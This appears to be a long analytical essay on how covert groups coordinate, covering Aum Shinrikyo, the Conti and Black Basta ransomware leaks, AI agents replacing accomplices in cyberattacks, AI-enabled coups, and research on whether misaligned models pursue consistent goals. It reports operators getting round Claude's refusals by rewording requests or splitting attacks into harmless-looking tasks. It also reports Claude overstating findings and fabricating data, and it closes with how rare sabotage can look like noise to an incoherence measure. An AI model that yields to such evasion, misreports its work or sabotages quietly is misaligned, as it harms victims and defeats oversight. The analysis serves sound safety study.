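Aum's leaders lived with many of their followers and could lock up the ones who wavered. Most covert groups can't supervise their members so closely. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro uses agency theory to explain how these groups try to control their members. Agency theory is the study of principal-agent problems, like those in Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

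A group's members don't want exactly what its leader wants. One member may prefer a bloodier attack than the leader thinks useful, and another may pocket the money for a safe house. The leader can't simply watch them, because a group that meets often is easy to find. So the leader has them send reports, account for their expenses and ask for permission. This gives the leader some control, but the police can intercept each message or ledger, and a captured ledger can identify people who have never met.

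A leader who stops asking for records is safer from the police but has less control over members. Boing Boing (2013), summarizing an article by Shapiro, describes the result as a "chaotic series of overlapping, self-defeating attacks". Successful leaders from the IRA to al-Qaeda therefore kept detailed records of pay, plans and spending, although the capture of leaders could then cause the whole group to collapse.

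In February 1999, for instance, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to an associate in Yemen to complain about the associate's accounts. They had no dates, many items were vague, and Zawahiri wanted to know why the man had bought a new fax machine. Alan Cullison, an American reporter, found the letter on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001.

The summary also says that people who join terrorist groups are by definition undisciplined and unbalanced. That seems wrong about Aum, whose weapons makers were mostly studious graduates, but Shapiro's argument holds without that claim. A group of sensible people who disagreed slightly about money or tactics would have the same need for records. The argument implies that a group whose members really agree could manage with fewer records. Aum came closer to such agreement than most groups but still ran its programmes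 badly, because devotion to Asahara didn't supply the missing expertise or make anyone willing to tell him that a project had failed.

### Conti's office

On 14 May 2021, the Conti gang attacked Ireland's public health service, shutting down almost all of its computer networks and forcing hospitals to cancel many outpatient appointments. Recovery took until September and cost an estimated $600 million or more. Conti was much larger than the invented gang that quarrelled over a chain of hospitals, but it had some of the same troubles, which became public in February 2022 when almost two years of its internal chats appeared online.

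Krebs on Security (2022) describes Conti, based on the group's chats, as organised much like a medium-sized company. It had separate departments for writing malicious code, testing it against security products, running servers, finding weaknesses in other people's software and breaking into networks. Each department had its own budget and managers, and a human resources department constantly interviewed recruits. The security company KELA (2022) also lists negotiators and people who researched targets using public sources.

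A gang manager called Mango counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 people on salaries twelve days later. Most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, paid in bitcoin on the 1st and the 15th. They worked five-day weeks in staggered shifts, so someone was always available to fix technical problems or negotiate with victims. When the gang advertised jobs at $2,000 a month, forum users said it was recruiting "galley slaves". Mango replied that good workers could earn more, and some programmers did make $5,000 to $10,000.

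Many of Conti's employees hated the work. They complained of going days without sleep and of managers who ignored requests for time off. Staff left so often that the gang was always recruiting, and rival gangs openly approached some of its senior members. Several times a week, somebody in the gang's chats begged for money to pay an overdue bill. In September 2020 an employee called Carter reported that the gang had forgotten to pay for a web domain, and so had probably lost control of hijacked computers that it could have held to ransom.

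Some people working with the ransomware group Conti didn't know who they were working for. A senior member called Professor read a security firm's analysis of another ransomware program, Ryuk, and was surprised to find his own code in it. Lawrence Abrams, a journalist who studied Conti's internal chats, thought the same managers had run both operations without telling some of the outside partners who carried out attacks.

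The chats also illustrate Shapiro's dilemma. The gang's boss, known as Stern, constantly pestered staff for reports, and many had to submit one every day, according to it-sa 365 (2022). Stern needed to know what the staff were doing, but the requests and replies became part of the evidence against the gang. Conti had also fired many employees over security breaches, which made it safer but left it short of trained people.

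On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the ransomware gang Conti announced its support for Russia, but some of its members sided with Ukraine. The security company Rapid7 (2022) reports that two days later the gang revised its statement to condemn the war. That same day, an account called ContiLeaks began to publish the gang's internal chats.

The split within Conti may not have caused the leak. KELA describes the suspected leaker as a Ukrainian researcher, and Krebs on Security also attributes the leak to one. If they are right, the declaration of support for Russia caused both the quarrel and the leak, and the leaker needn't have been one of the disgruntled members. The gang was also in trouble before the invasion. The Intercept (2022) reports that on 21 February, employees read that their boss had gone into hiding and that Conti couldn't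 pay everyone's salary. The gang asked them to take two or three months off.

Even so, Rapid7 saw Conti return to normal operations by 9 March. In April the gang attacked the government of Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in May. Anyone who concluded from the chats in early March that Conti was finished would have been wrong about the next two months.

### Black Basta

Some of Conti's people and methods apparently remained active after the name disappeared later that year. Cloudflare's *Black Basta’s blunder* (2025) links Black Basta to Ryuk and Conti. Black Basta appeared in April 2022, and its victims included the American hospital operator Ascension, Britain's BT Group and the German arms maker Rheinmetall, according to CyberInsider.

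On 11 February 2025 a person using the name ExploitWhispers posted a year of Black Basta's internal chats, from September 2023 to September 2024. The leak went largely unnoticed for nine days. SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group’s Inner Workings* quotes a note suggesting that the leaker acted because the gang had hacked Russian banks. Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* explains that Russia lets such gangs operate as long as they don't cause trouble at home. Black Basta had broken this main rule before its chats leaked, whereas Conti's leak followed its declaration of support for the Russian state.

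In the chats, Black Basta subordinates criticised the gang's leader for targeting a Russian bank, which they saw as a risk. TechSpot reports that the arrest of another leader had made them more afraid of the police.

According to Security Affairs, some Black Basta operators also took ransoms and then failed to provide working tools to unlock the files, a problem that doesn't stand out in the accounts of Conti. An operator who does this earns the same money for less work, but future victims have less reason to pay anyone in the gang. Some members therefore hurt the others' business even though they all wanted ransoms. By early 2025, key members had left for other groups and the gang had largely stopped its attacks.

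| Group | Goal unity | Coordination | Consistency over time | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | High among the leaders, partly through coercion; many other members didn't know about the attacks | Poor: rank and secrecy kept information from those who needed it | High for the aim, low for the means | All biological and many chemical attacks failed; the two large sarin attacks killed 21 people |
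| Conti | Partial: staff shared an interest in money but split over the war | Good enough to run shifts around the clock, poor at paying bills | High: operations resumed within weeks of the leak | Careless with its own systems, highly effective against victims |
| Black Basta | Partial: some operators profited at the gang's expense | Strained by arrests and quarrels | Nearly three years of attacks, then a collapse | Broke into major companies but didn't always unlock their files |

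Aum had the most goal unity of the three groups, and Conti was probably the best coordinated. Conti didn't need much goal unity because it paid wages. An employee who tested code for $1,500 a month didn't have to care which hospital the gang attacked, and may not have known which one it was.

### Does disorder make a group less dangerous?

As with state hacking, outsiders mostly see the criminal and terrorist groups that somebody betrayed or caught, and badly run groups are more likely to be among them. These cases are therefore weak evidence that most such groups are too badly run to do much harm.

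If outsiders see inside badly run gangs more often than well-run ones, the record could make gangs look much less organized than they are. Suppose there are 100 gangs, half of them well run, and outsiders see inside one in ten of the well-run gangs and half of the badly run ones. They will have records from 5 well-run gangs and 25 badly run ones, so 83% of the gangs on record will be badly run, compared with 50% of all gangs. Researchers can't correct for this bias because nobody knows the real exposure rates.

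But groups also attract attention by succeeding. Police and researchers studied Aum closely because it had attacked the Tokyo subway. Leaks don't come only from failing gangs either, since The Intercept called Conti the most successful ransomware gang then in operation. Conti's chats can't show how common disorder is, but they show that a leading gang could forget to pay for its servers. Krebs on Security called Conti "highly effective — if also remarkably inefficient".

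Chat logs may make a group look more disorderly than it was, because people write more messages about an unpaid bill than about one paid on time. Most legitimate companies would probably look worse if a stranger read two years of their internal messages. It would help to compare Conti's organisation with that of a software company with 80 employees, but nobody seems to have done so.

An outsider's impression of a group also depends on which part of it is visible. Danzig and colleagues point out that somebody who knew only about Aum's nuclear ambitions, which included a plan to mine uranium, would have thought the sect malicious but basically harmless, while somebody who saw only its chemical programme would have thought it formidable. Timing mattered too, because the biological programme was active in 1990, idle for the next two years and active again in 1993. Danzig and colleagues' own view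 was incomplete, since the head of that programme was among the prisoners who wouldn't or couldn't speak to them.

Experts have drawn different lessons from Aum's failures. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that a paranoid, fantasy-prone sect may be among the groups least suited to such work, and that mass-casualty bioterrorism is harder than people often claim. Danzig and colleagues agree that the biological programme failed badly and its methods were often bizarre, but they stress that when one design or weapon didn't work, Aum eventually tried another. They compare the danger to Russian roulette, in which a series of empty chambers doesn't make the gun safe.

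Both can be right, since Rosenau was writing about one kind of weapon and Danzig and colleagues about the whole group. The sect failed at biological weapons but then killed people with chemical ones, so its biological failures would have been a poor reason to ignore it.

As with the invented hospital gang, persistence helps when a failed attempt doesn't put anyone on guard, and Aum was able to make many such attempts. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings in 1993, police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The police later found chemical evidence that the sect had been making sarin, but Japan had no law against making poison gas, so they couldn't prosecute without tying Aum to a particular crime.

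Police attention slowed Aum down whenever the sect's leaders noticed it. They dismantled their earlier facilities after the arrests for land fraud and their biological equipment after the 1993 visit, but neither interruption lasted. Some failures drew no police attention. The sect's first biological attacks, in 1990, were so ineffective that nobody outside the sect noticed or investigated them.

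## Does AI give human attackers the coordination they lacked?

Conti's boss had to pester staff for reports, Asahara locked up a follower who wavered, and Zawahiri had to write to Yemen about a fax machine. An attacker who uses AI agents instead of accomplices might avoid such problems, because agents don't need a share of the ransom or time off, and they don't take the other side in a war.

If one of the four people in the invented hospital gang could get AI agents to do the work of the other three, the attack would look much more like the version in which one person ran everything.

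Having fewer accomplices also means having fewer people who might talk. Suppose each accomplice has a 5% chance of betraying the leader in a given year, independently of the others. With $n$ accomplices, the chance that nobody does so is $0.95^n$:

- With 80 accomplices, roughly the size of Conti, it is about 2%.
- With three accomplices it is about 86%.
- With none it is 100%.

Real betrayals aren't independent, since one arrest or one war can lead several people to betray a group at once. Even a lone attacker's files can leak, because a leak doesn't require a traitor. Conti's chats may have leaked without one.

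Replacing accomplices with AI agents helps most with unity of goals, because one person can't split into factions. It should also help coordination, since agents can work from the same instructions and write to the same files, although somebody has to set this up. It helps much less with consistency over time. Asahara kept changing his demands, and a workforce of obedient agents would have let him change them faster. Execution could improve or get worse, because agents have skills the attacker lacks but also make mistakes.

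### An extortionist without a gang

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an early case in which a criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

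Conti had separate staff to research victims, break into networks and negotiate. In this case, Claude did much of the work in all three jobs. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and drafted "profit plans" that listed several ways to make money from the same data, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data or blackmailing individuals. The invented hospital gang split over whether to demand a ransom or sell the data quietly, but here one person could choose.

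The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude consulted throughout, but these were only preferences, and Claude made many of the tactical and strategic decisions. Anthropic concluded that one operator with AI could have the impact of an entire criminal team. The number of victims supports this, but the company didn't say how many paid, and stealing data isn't necessarily as damaging as shutting down a health service's computers, as Conti did in Ireland.

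### A state group that delegated the work

The second case involves a group that already had plenty of people and money. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a campaign detected that September to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

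Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. One instance of Claude could break a job into smaller tasks and give them to other instances. Claude typically worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

The estimate measures work rather than authority, most of which stayed with people. They chose the targets, decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and had the final say on what to steal. Office staff can likewise do 90% of the work while their manager approves every important decision.

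Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It gave the operators passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so they had to check any success it reported. Asahara also received false reports of success, because his followers wanted to please him. Replacing them with AI would have removed the flattery and the fear of punishment, but the reports would still have been unreliable.

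The agents didn't need to share the group's goal, as long as the people giving the orders agreed on it. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Conti's outside partners could similarly help with an operation without knowing who ran it.

During the campaign, Claude wrote detailed records that let one operator take over from another, and there were signs that the group passed its access to additional teams. Those teams would still have had to agree on what they wanted and tell one another what they were doing, so the campaign isn't an example of a group shrinking to one person.

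### Lone operators and shared instructions in 2026

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. It did at least some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 attacks from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). The database includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, so part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for AI.

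Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed accounts, covering operations from December 2025 to August 2026. In the clearest example of a one-person operation, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist pursued 42 targets and got into at least 14 of them, then built a public search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement, a job that might once have gone to a team of programmers and analysts.

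Governments have also used AI to operate with fewer staff. A Chinese intelligence operation that monitored religious groups once employed many teams of analysts, but by 2026 a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month. One operator ran four lines of work at once.

AI can also help small groups run more operations at once. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Thirteen of their agents collected material on a schedule, even when the hackers were away. The agents saved target lists and instructions between sessions, so nobody had to remember where a campaign had stopped. This made the group more consistent over time, but only in carrying out a plan that somebody had already chosen and that the hackers could still abandon.

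In some propaganda operations, AI improved coordination without reducing the number of people involved. Anthropic found that a central set of instructions let people produce matching material without coordinating with, or even knowing, one another. In a network aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK, a shared AI agent kept files of approved sources and banned words. A committee still reviewed the output, and Anthropic couldn't establish how centralised the network was.

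AI can also help leaders control the people they still need. At a radio station in the Central African Republic, a Russian-run operation had Claude write contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also wrote the criteria for scoring employees' articles and recommended whom to fire. When Claude pointed out the political bias in the scoring, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. The terrorist leaders Shapiro describes had to spend time reading reports to supervise their members, and a model could read the reports for them.

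These tools also make it harder for outsiders to judge how united an opponent is. Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, seemed to work separately and had their own tools. Anthropic concluded that they belonged to one operation because their approaches and objectives matched. That may be right, but matching methods are weaker evidence of a common plan when attackers use the same models and can download the same attack software. Jervis's observers would have been especially likely to attribute such attacks to a single actor.

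By autumn 2026 some attacks needed no human decisions once they had started. Google's analysts believe Russian-speaking hackers carried out the first cyberattack run entirely by AI, from finding a weakness to breaking in (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). (The database's 25 autonomous attacks include earlier ones, so the database presumably defines autonomy more loosely.) The hackers' tools also included a program that locked rival attackers out of the same machines. Even if AI reduces quarrels within a group, as it may, it doesn't give separate groups a reason to stop competing.

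The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks in Switzerland that used AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.

### Coups with fewer people

Seizing a country normally takes far more cooperation than extorting a hospital. In August 1991, hardliners who held some of the most powerful offices in the Soviet Union tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power. They still depended on other people to carry out their orders, and the coup collapsed within three days after elite troops balked at storming the Russian parliament building.

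Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might seize power without persuading many people to help. They describe three ways in which this could become possible:

- A head of state or company could replace staff with AIs that are openly loyal to that leader, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
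- Somebody could give AIs a secret loyalty. The AIs would appear to serve an army or a government while really serving one person, and might pass the loyalty on to the systems they help to build.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI, and use it to plan, hack or develop weapons far better than anyone who might oppose them.

Saddam Hussein weakened his armed forces to protect himself from coups. A ruler whose AI commanders couldn't disobey wouldn't have to give up coordination to prevent coups. But the ruler's judgement would matter more, because fewer people could delay or quietly ignore a foolish order.

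Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, that auditors check models for secret loyalties, and that several groups share access to the most powerful systems. These measures would make a plotter depend on other people again, or on an AI that might refuse.

Some of the 2026 misuse cases show AI taking over work that officials or engineers might have refused to do, though none of the cases is a coup. According to Anthropic, a consultant used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, and the consultant designed it to get around the law requiring a court order for certain records. A human engineering team might have included somebody who objected or spoke to a journalist.

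Claude sometimes refuses. It wouldn't name real people as militants for the Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic. Naming them would have exposed them to action by the security forces. In China, it refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". A plotter can reword a refused request and put it to a model again, whereas a human official who refuses an order remembers it and can warn others.

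### Mistakes

Agents make their own errors, which is the most obvious objection to the claim that AI turns a divided gang into a capable planner. In November 2025, Anthropic still regarded Claude's false claims of success as an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. The attack that Google reported a year later suggests that attackers have found ways around this obstacle, at least against some targets. One criminal group's agents retested each finding before adding it to a report, and the French-speaking activist had agents check the findings of different models.

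AI hasn't eliminated attackers' errors. Otto reports that after two software flaws became public in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. The automated attack tools also left traces that investigators could follow.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attack on any one organisation has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. An extortionist who tries 30 organisations has a 96% chance of getting into at least one, since

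$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96.$$

A criminal who will take money from anyone can therefore tolerate a very unreliable workforce. Someone who must get into one particular hospital still has a 10% chance, and may not get a second try if the first sets off an alarm. A coup is more like the hospital case, because the plotters have to succeed against one particular government and may go to prison if they fail.

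People also keep making mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran a large automated operation but exposed a server's address and the login details for some tools.

### Physical work

Attackers still need people for some tasks. A Chinese company behind more than 20 deceptive dating apps created over 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic found that the company also hired gig workers for live video calls, which the personas couldn't make. The apps showed roughly one real person for every three AI personas.

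Building weapons with AI's help is harder. A group in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing guidance software for a rocket, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group's rocket test apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. AI could have given Aum Shinrikyo some of the expertise it lacked, but the sect would still have needed people to build and run its factory.

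This objection is therefore strong for terrorism and weak for data theft, where nearly all the work happens on computers. For coups, its strength depends on how soon machines can replace soldiers. In 2026 a small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to develop software for a drone swarm that could choose human targets and attack without anyone's approval. The team had reached the stage of simulations and tests on real circuit boards. People would have to build and launch a working swarm, but nobody would have to agree to each attack, unlike in 1991, when Soviet troops would have had to.

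### Who can see the attacker's messages?

An attacker who uses a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers, usually sends that provider their instructions. This brings back Shapiro's dilemma in a new form, because the attacker no longer has to trust a dozen accomplices but now depends on a company that may read the messages, close the account and call the police. After detecting the espionage campaign in September 2025, Anthropic spent ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations.

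Monitoring also limits what attackers can get from a model. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu had to use some of Anthropic's weakest models, because the safeguards on better ones blocked such work. But banned users often return. In May 2026 Anthropic removed a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, including for work on making a virus more dangerous. The operator was back within days and later, when Claude refused a request, sent it to other companies' models.

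The activist who attacked European political parties used only stolen access keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Criminals who buy stolen keys still have to trust the seller, even though they don't have to trust a gang. One group that offered cheap access to Claude secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their login details.

Attackers can avoid the provider by downloading an open model and running it on their own machines. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective but thinks it impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can turn to open models. Rescorla says the best open models, which are Chinese, have historically lagged the leading closed models by about six months to a year. A provider's refusal may therefore only delay an attacker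 until an open model catches up. The automated attack that Google described already used both hosted and local models.

Anthropic mainly sees people who use Claude, so its reports miss anyone who works alone on a local model and never gets caught, the kind of attacker for whom AI would best replace accomplices. Anthropic's 2026 report also covers notable cases rather than typical ones, so it can't show whether the average criminal group is getting smaller.

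Governments can escape this kind of monitoring more easily than most criminals because they can afford to run models on their own computers. When Anthropic banned the consultant who was building Mali's surveillance platform, the consultant lost an AI that had been doing the work of an engineering team, but the ban didn't affect the platform, which already ran on local models.

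## Does a misaligned model pursue one goal consistently?

The hackers, activists and consultants who used Claude supplied the goals, so their agents only had to work towards them. A misaligned model would have to keep to a goal that nobody gave it. A model that pursued the same goal in every conversation would resemble the patient planner who attacks the hospitals alone, while one whose misbehaviour had a different aim each time would be more like a faulty machine. Such a model could still do great harm if it ran a hospital's backups.

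### Arguments for consistency

One argument for consistency is that inconsistent preferences cost money. Suppose a company's purchasing agent prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A. It has a contract with C. A broker offers to switch it to B for one euro, and it accepts because it prefers B to C. It pays another euro to switch from B to A, and a third to switch from A to C. It is now back with C and three euros poorer, and the broker can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) investigates whether such cases can justify all of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice.

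In that theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

Here $Cr(s)$ is the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state $s$, and $U(s_a)$ is the utility of the outcome of taking action $a$ in that state. An agent that chooses this way has something like one fixed goal, which $U$ describes.

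Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out how the argument applies to advanced AI. Mathematicians have proved that an agent acts as though it maximises expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: it can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and refuse when the chance of C is high enough.
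- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when somebody mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

According to this argument, advanced AI will meet all four conditions because developers will work hard to make it competent, and an AI that anyone could exploit for money wouldn't be competent.

Bales points out that nobody has shown that an agent that violates continuity faces a certain loss. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of C and still pay a penny when the risk is one in a billion, which is odd but isn't a money pump. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) challenges the argument for completeness. Suppose the purchasing agent can't rank suppliers A and B at all. A broker might move it from A to B, then from B to a slightly worse contract with A. Nobody can pump the agent if it never chooses an option that it likes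 less than one it has already turned down, even though it still can't rank the suppliers.

Even a successful money-pump argument would not establish everything the threat models assume. An agent that cares only about answering the current question well can meet all four conditions, and so can one that wants to do whatever its current user asks. The conditions rule out conflicting preferences but don't specify a goal. Bales concludes that working out what goals an AI is likely to develop can matter more than formally modeling how it decides.

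The other argument is that training on long tasks should favour models that hold on to an aim and get round obstacles, because developers reward success on those tasks. For example, a model that spends a day moving a hospital's records to a new system may find a server down, a password missing and a file format changed. It succeeds only if it keeps finding other ways to reach the same outcome. An outside observer could reasonably describe such a model as wanting the outcome, whatever goes on inside it.

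This argument is more convincing, because developers are deliberately training models for long tasks. But it supports consistency within a task better than consistency across tasks. An employee can finish every project on time without having one ambition that all the projects serve. The model's goal during a task is also usually one that somebody assigned. To behave like Sable or Agent-4, a model would need a goal of its own that persists whatever task it is given.

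### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they often sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, they rarely seem to be pursuing a particular goal, and a small change in the wording of a request can produce a different mistake.

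Sohl-Dickstein tested the hypothesis by asking 14 scientists for their opinions, without telling them what it was. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also compiled a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself.

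Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and pointed out several weaknesses. The raters were few, had similar backgrounds and knew Sohl-Dickstein personally. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, probably because they understood the word differently. People may also call behaviour incoherent when it is too complicated for them to follow, so a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because its reasons are harder to guess.

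Readers who commented on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* found further problems. The institutions on the list were all notable, and institutions that are neither clever nor well organised seldom become notable. Among notable institutions, the cleverer ones may therefore look more chaotic even if cleverness and organisation are unrelated in general. Raters also seem to have mistaken simple behaviour for coherent behaviour. An oak tree's behaviour is easy to describe, but an oak that needed water wouldn't pull a lever that dispensed it.

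The writer Gwern questioned whether the result would be reassuring even if it were true, since people may be far less consistent than amoebas but still kill them whenever they pour bleach down a drain. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with ten times the capability and half the coherence would then be five times as effective. Gwern's argument is a good reason not to treat a disorderly AI as harmless, but it doesn't show whether the harm would come from a plan or from carelessness.

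### Splitting error into bias and variance

Opinions about AI models are weak evidence of how the models behave. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore measured behaviour directly. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team, which did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They gave a model the same question many times and looked at whether its wrong answers agreed with one another, using a standard formula from statistics:

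$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions $i$ in a set:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

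The score ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question, to 1, when all of the error comes from variation between tries. It depends on the make-up of the errors, so a model can make fewer errors than another and still score higher.

Suppose two models answer a multiple-choice question with options A, B, C and D, where A is right, and each model chooses A 60% of the time. When wrong, one model always chooses B, while the other spreads its errors evenly over B, C and D. We write each answer as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so the right answer is $(1,0,0,0)$ and has an error of 0. A wrong answer differs from it in two places, so its squared error is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. Both models are wrong 40% of the time, so each has an average squared error of $0.4 \times 2 = 0.80$.

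| | One-track model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (A, B, C, D) | 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 |
| Bias squared | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.4² + 3 × 0.133² = 0.21 |
| Variance (the rest) | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.80 = 0.73 |

The one-track model scores above 0 even though it only ever makes one mistake, because it still alternates between A and B, which counts as variance.

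Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula that measures distances between probabilities with something other than squared error, and they often let models give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. They report the same general pattern with squared error.

### Longer reasoning, more varied mistakes

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025. The models answered science and general-knowledge questions, tried to fix bugs in real software, and responded to questions about topics such as their own survival. For the software task, the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempted fix passed. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. On the multiple-choice tests, they varied the examples placed before each question, using ten different sets and collecting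 three answers for each.

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions on which the models did more reasoning. It also rose with the number of actions in the software task. The researchers asked some of the survival questions without answer options as well. This left no right answer from which to measure bias, but they could measure how much the replies varied. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different reply almost every time to one question about being disconnected.

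Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence, though the two halves were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a short chain of plausible reasoning can support only a few of the options, while a long one can support more. In that case, the pattern comes from the questions, not the models. This is a fair objection to claims about what causes the variation, but it matters less for predicting what kind of mistakes to expect after long reasoning.

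Faulty answer keys could also make errors on easy questions look more consistent than they are. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys are correct. If a key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time will seem to have a pure bias. Such questions would have the most influence in easy groups, where a model makes few real errors.

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions, but slightly less consistent or unchanged on the hardest ones, a trend Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy.

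In the synthetic experiment, the researchers built in the goal, so they knew what it was. They trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, then followed its own predictions. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, meaning that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The smaller networks tended to get stuck partway, which kept their variance down.

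Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the one-track model in the example, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.015 and the error-incoherence from 0.60 to about 0.04, making its preference for B over the other wrong options obvious.

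An agent acting in the world usually can't repeat an action, such as deleting a database, 32 times and average the results. It could compare several plans before acting, though, and cooperating copies of a model might do the same for one another. Letting models reason for longer, which may help them catch their own mistakes, also made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the rise in inconsistency when models reasoned for longer on their own.

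### Sabotage that looks like noise

Now suppose a model answers correctly 99% of the time and picks the same harmful option in the other 1%. Its average answer is 0.99 for A and 0.01 for the harmful option, so

$$\text{Bias}^2 = 0.01^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.0002, \qquad \text{Error} = 0.01 \times 2 = 0.02,$$

and its error-incoherence is $0.0198/0.02 = 0.99$. Every one of its errors is the same act of sabotage, but by this measure it is almost pure noise.

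The same thing happens with any rare error. A model that is wrong with probability $e$, and always in the same way, scores $1 - e$, while one that spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options scores $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}e$. At an error rate of 40%, the scores are 0.60 and 0.73. At 1% they are 0.990 and 0.993, so the score hardly distinguishes sabotage from random error. Thirty answers to a question may also miss sabotage at the 1% rate, because the chance of seeing it at least once is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or about 26%.

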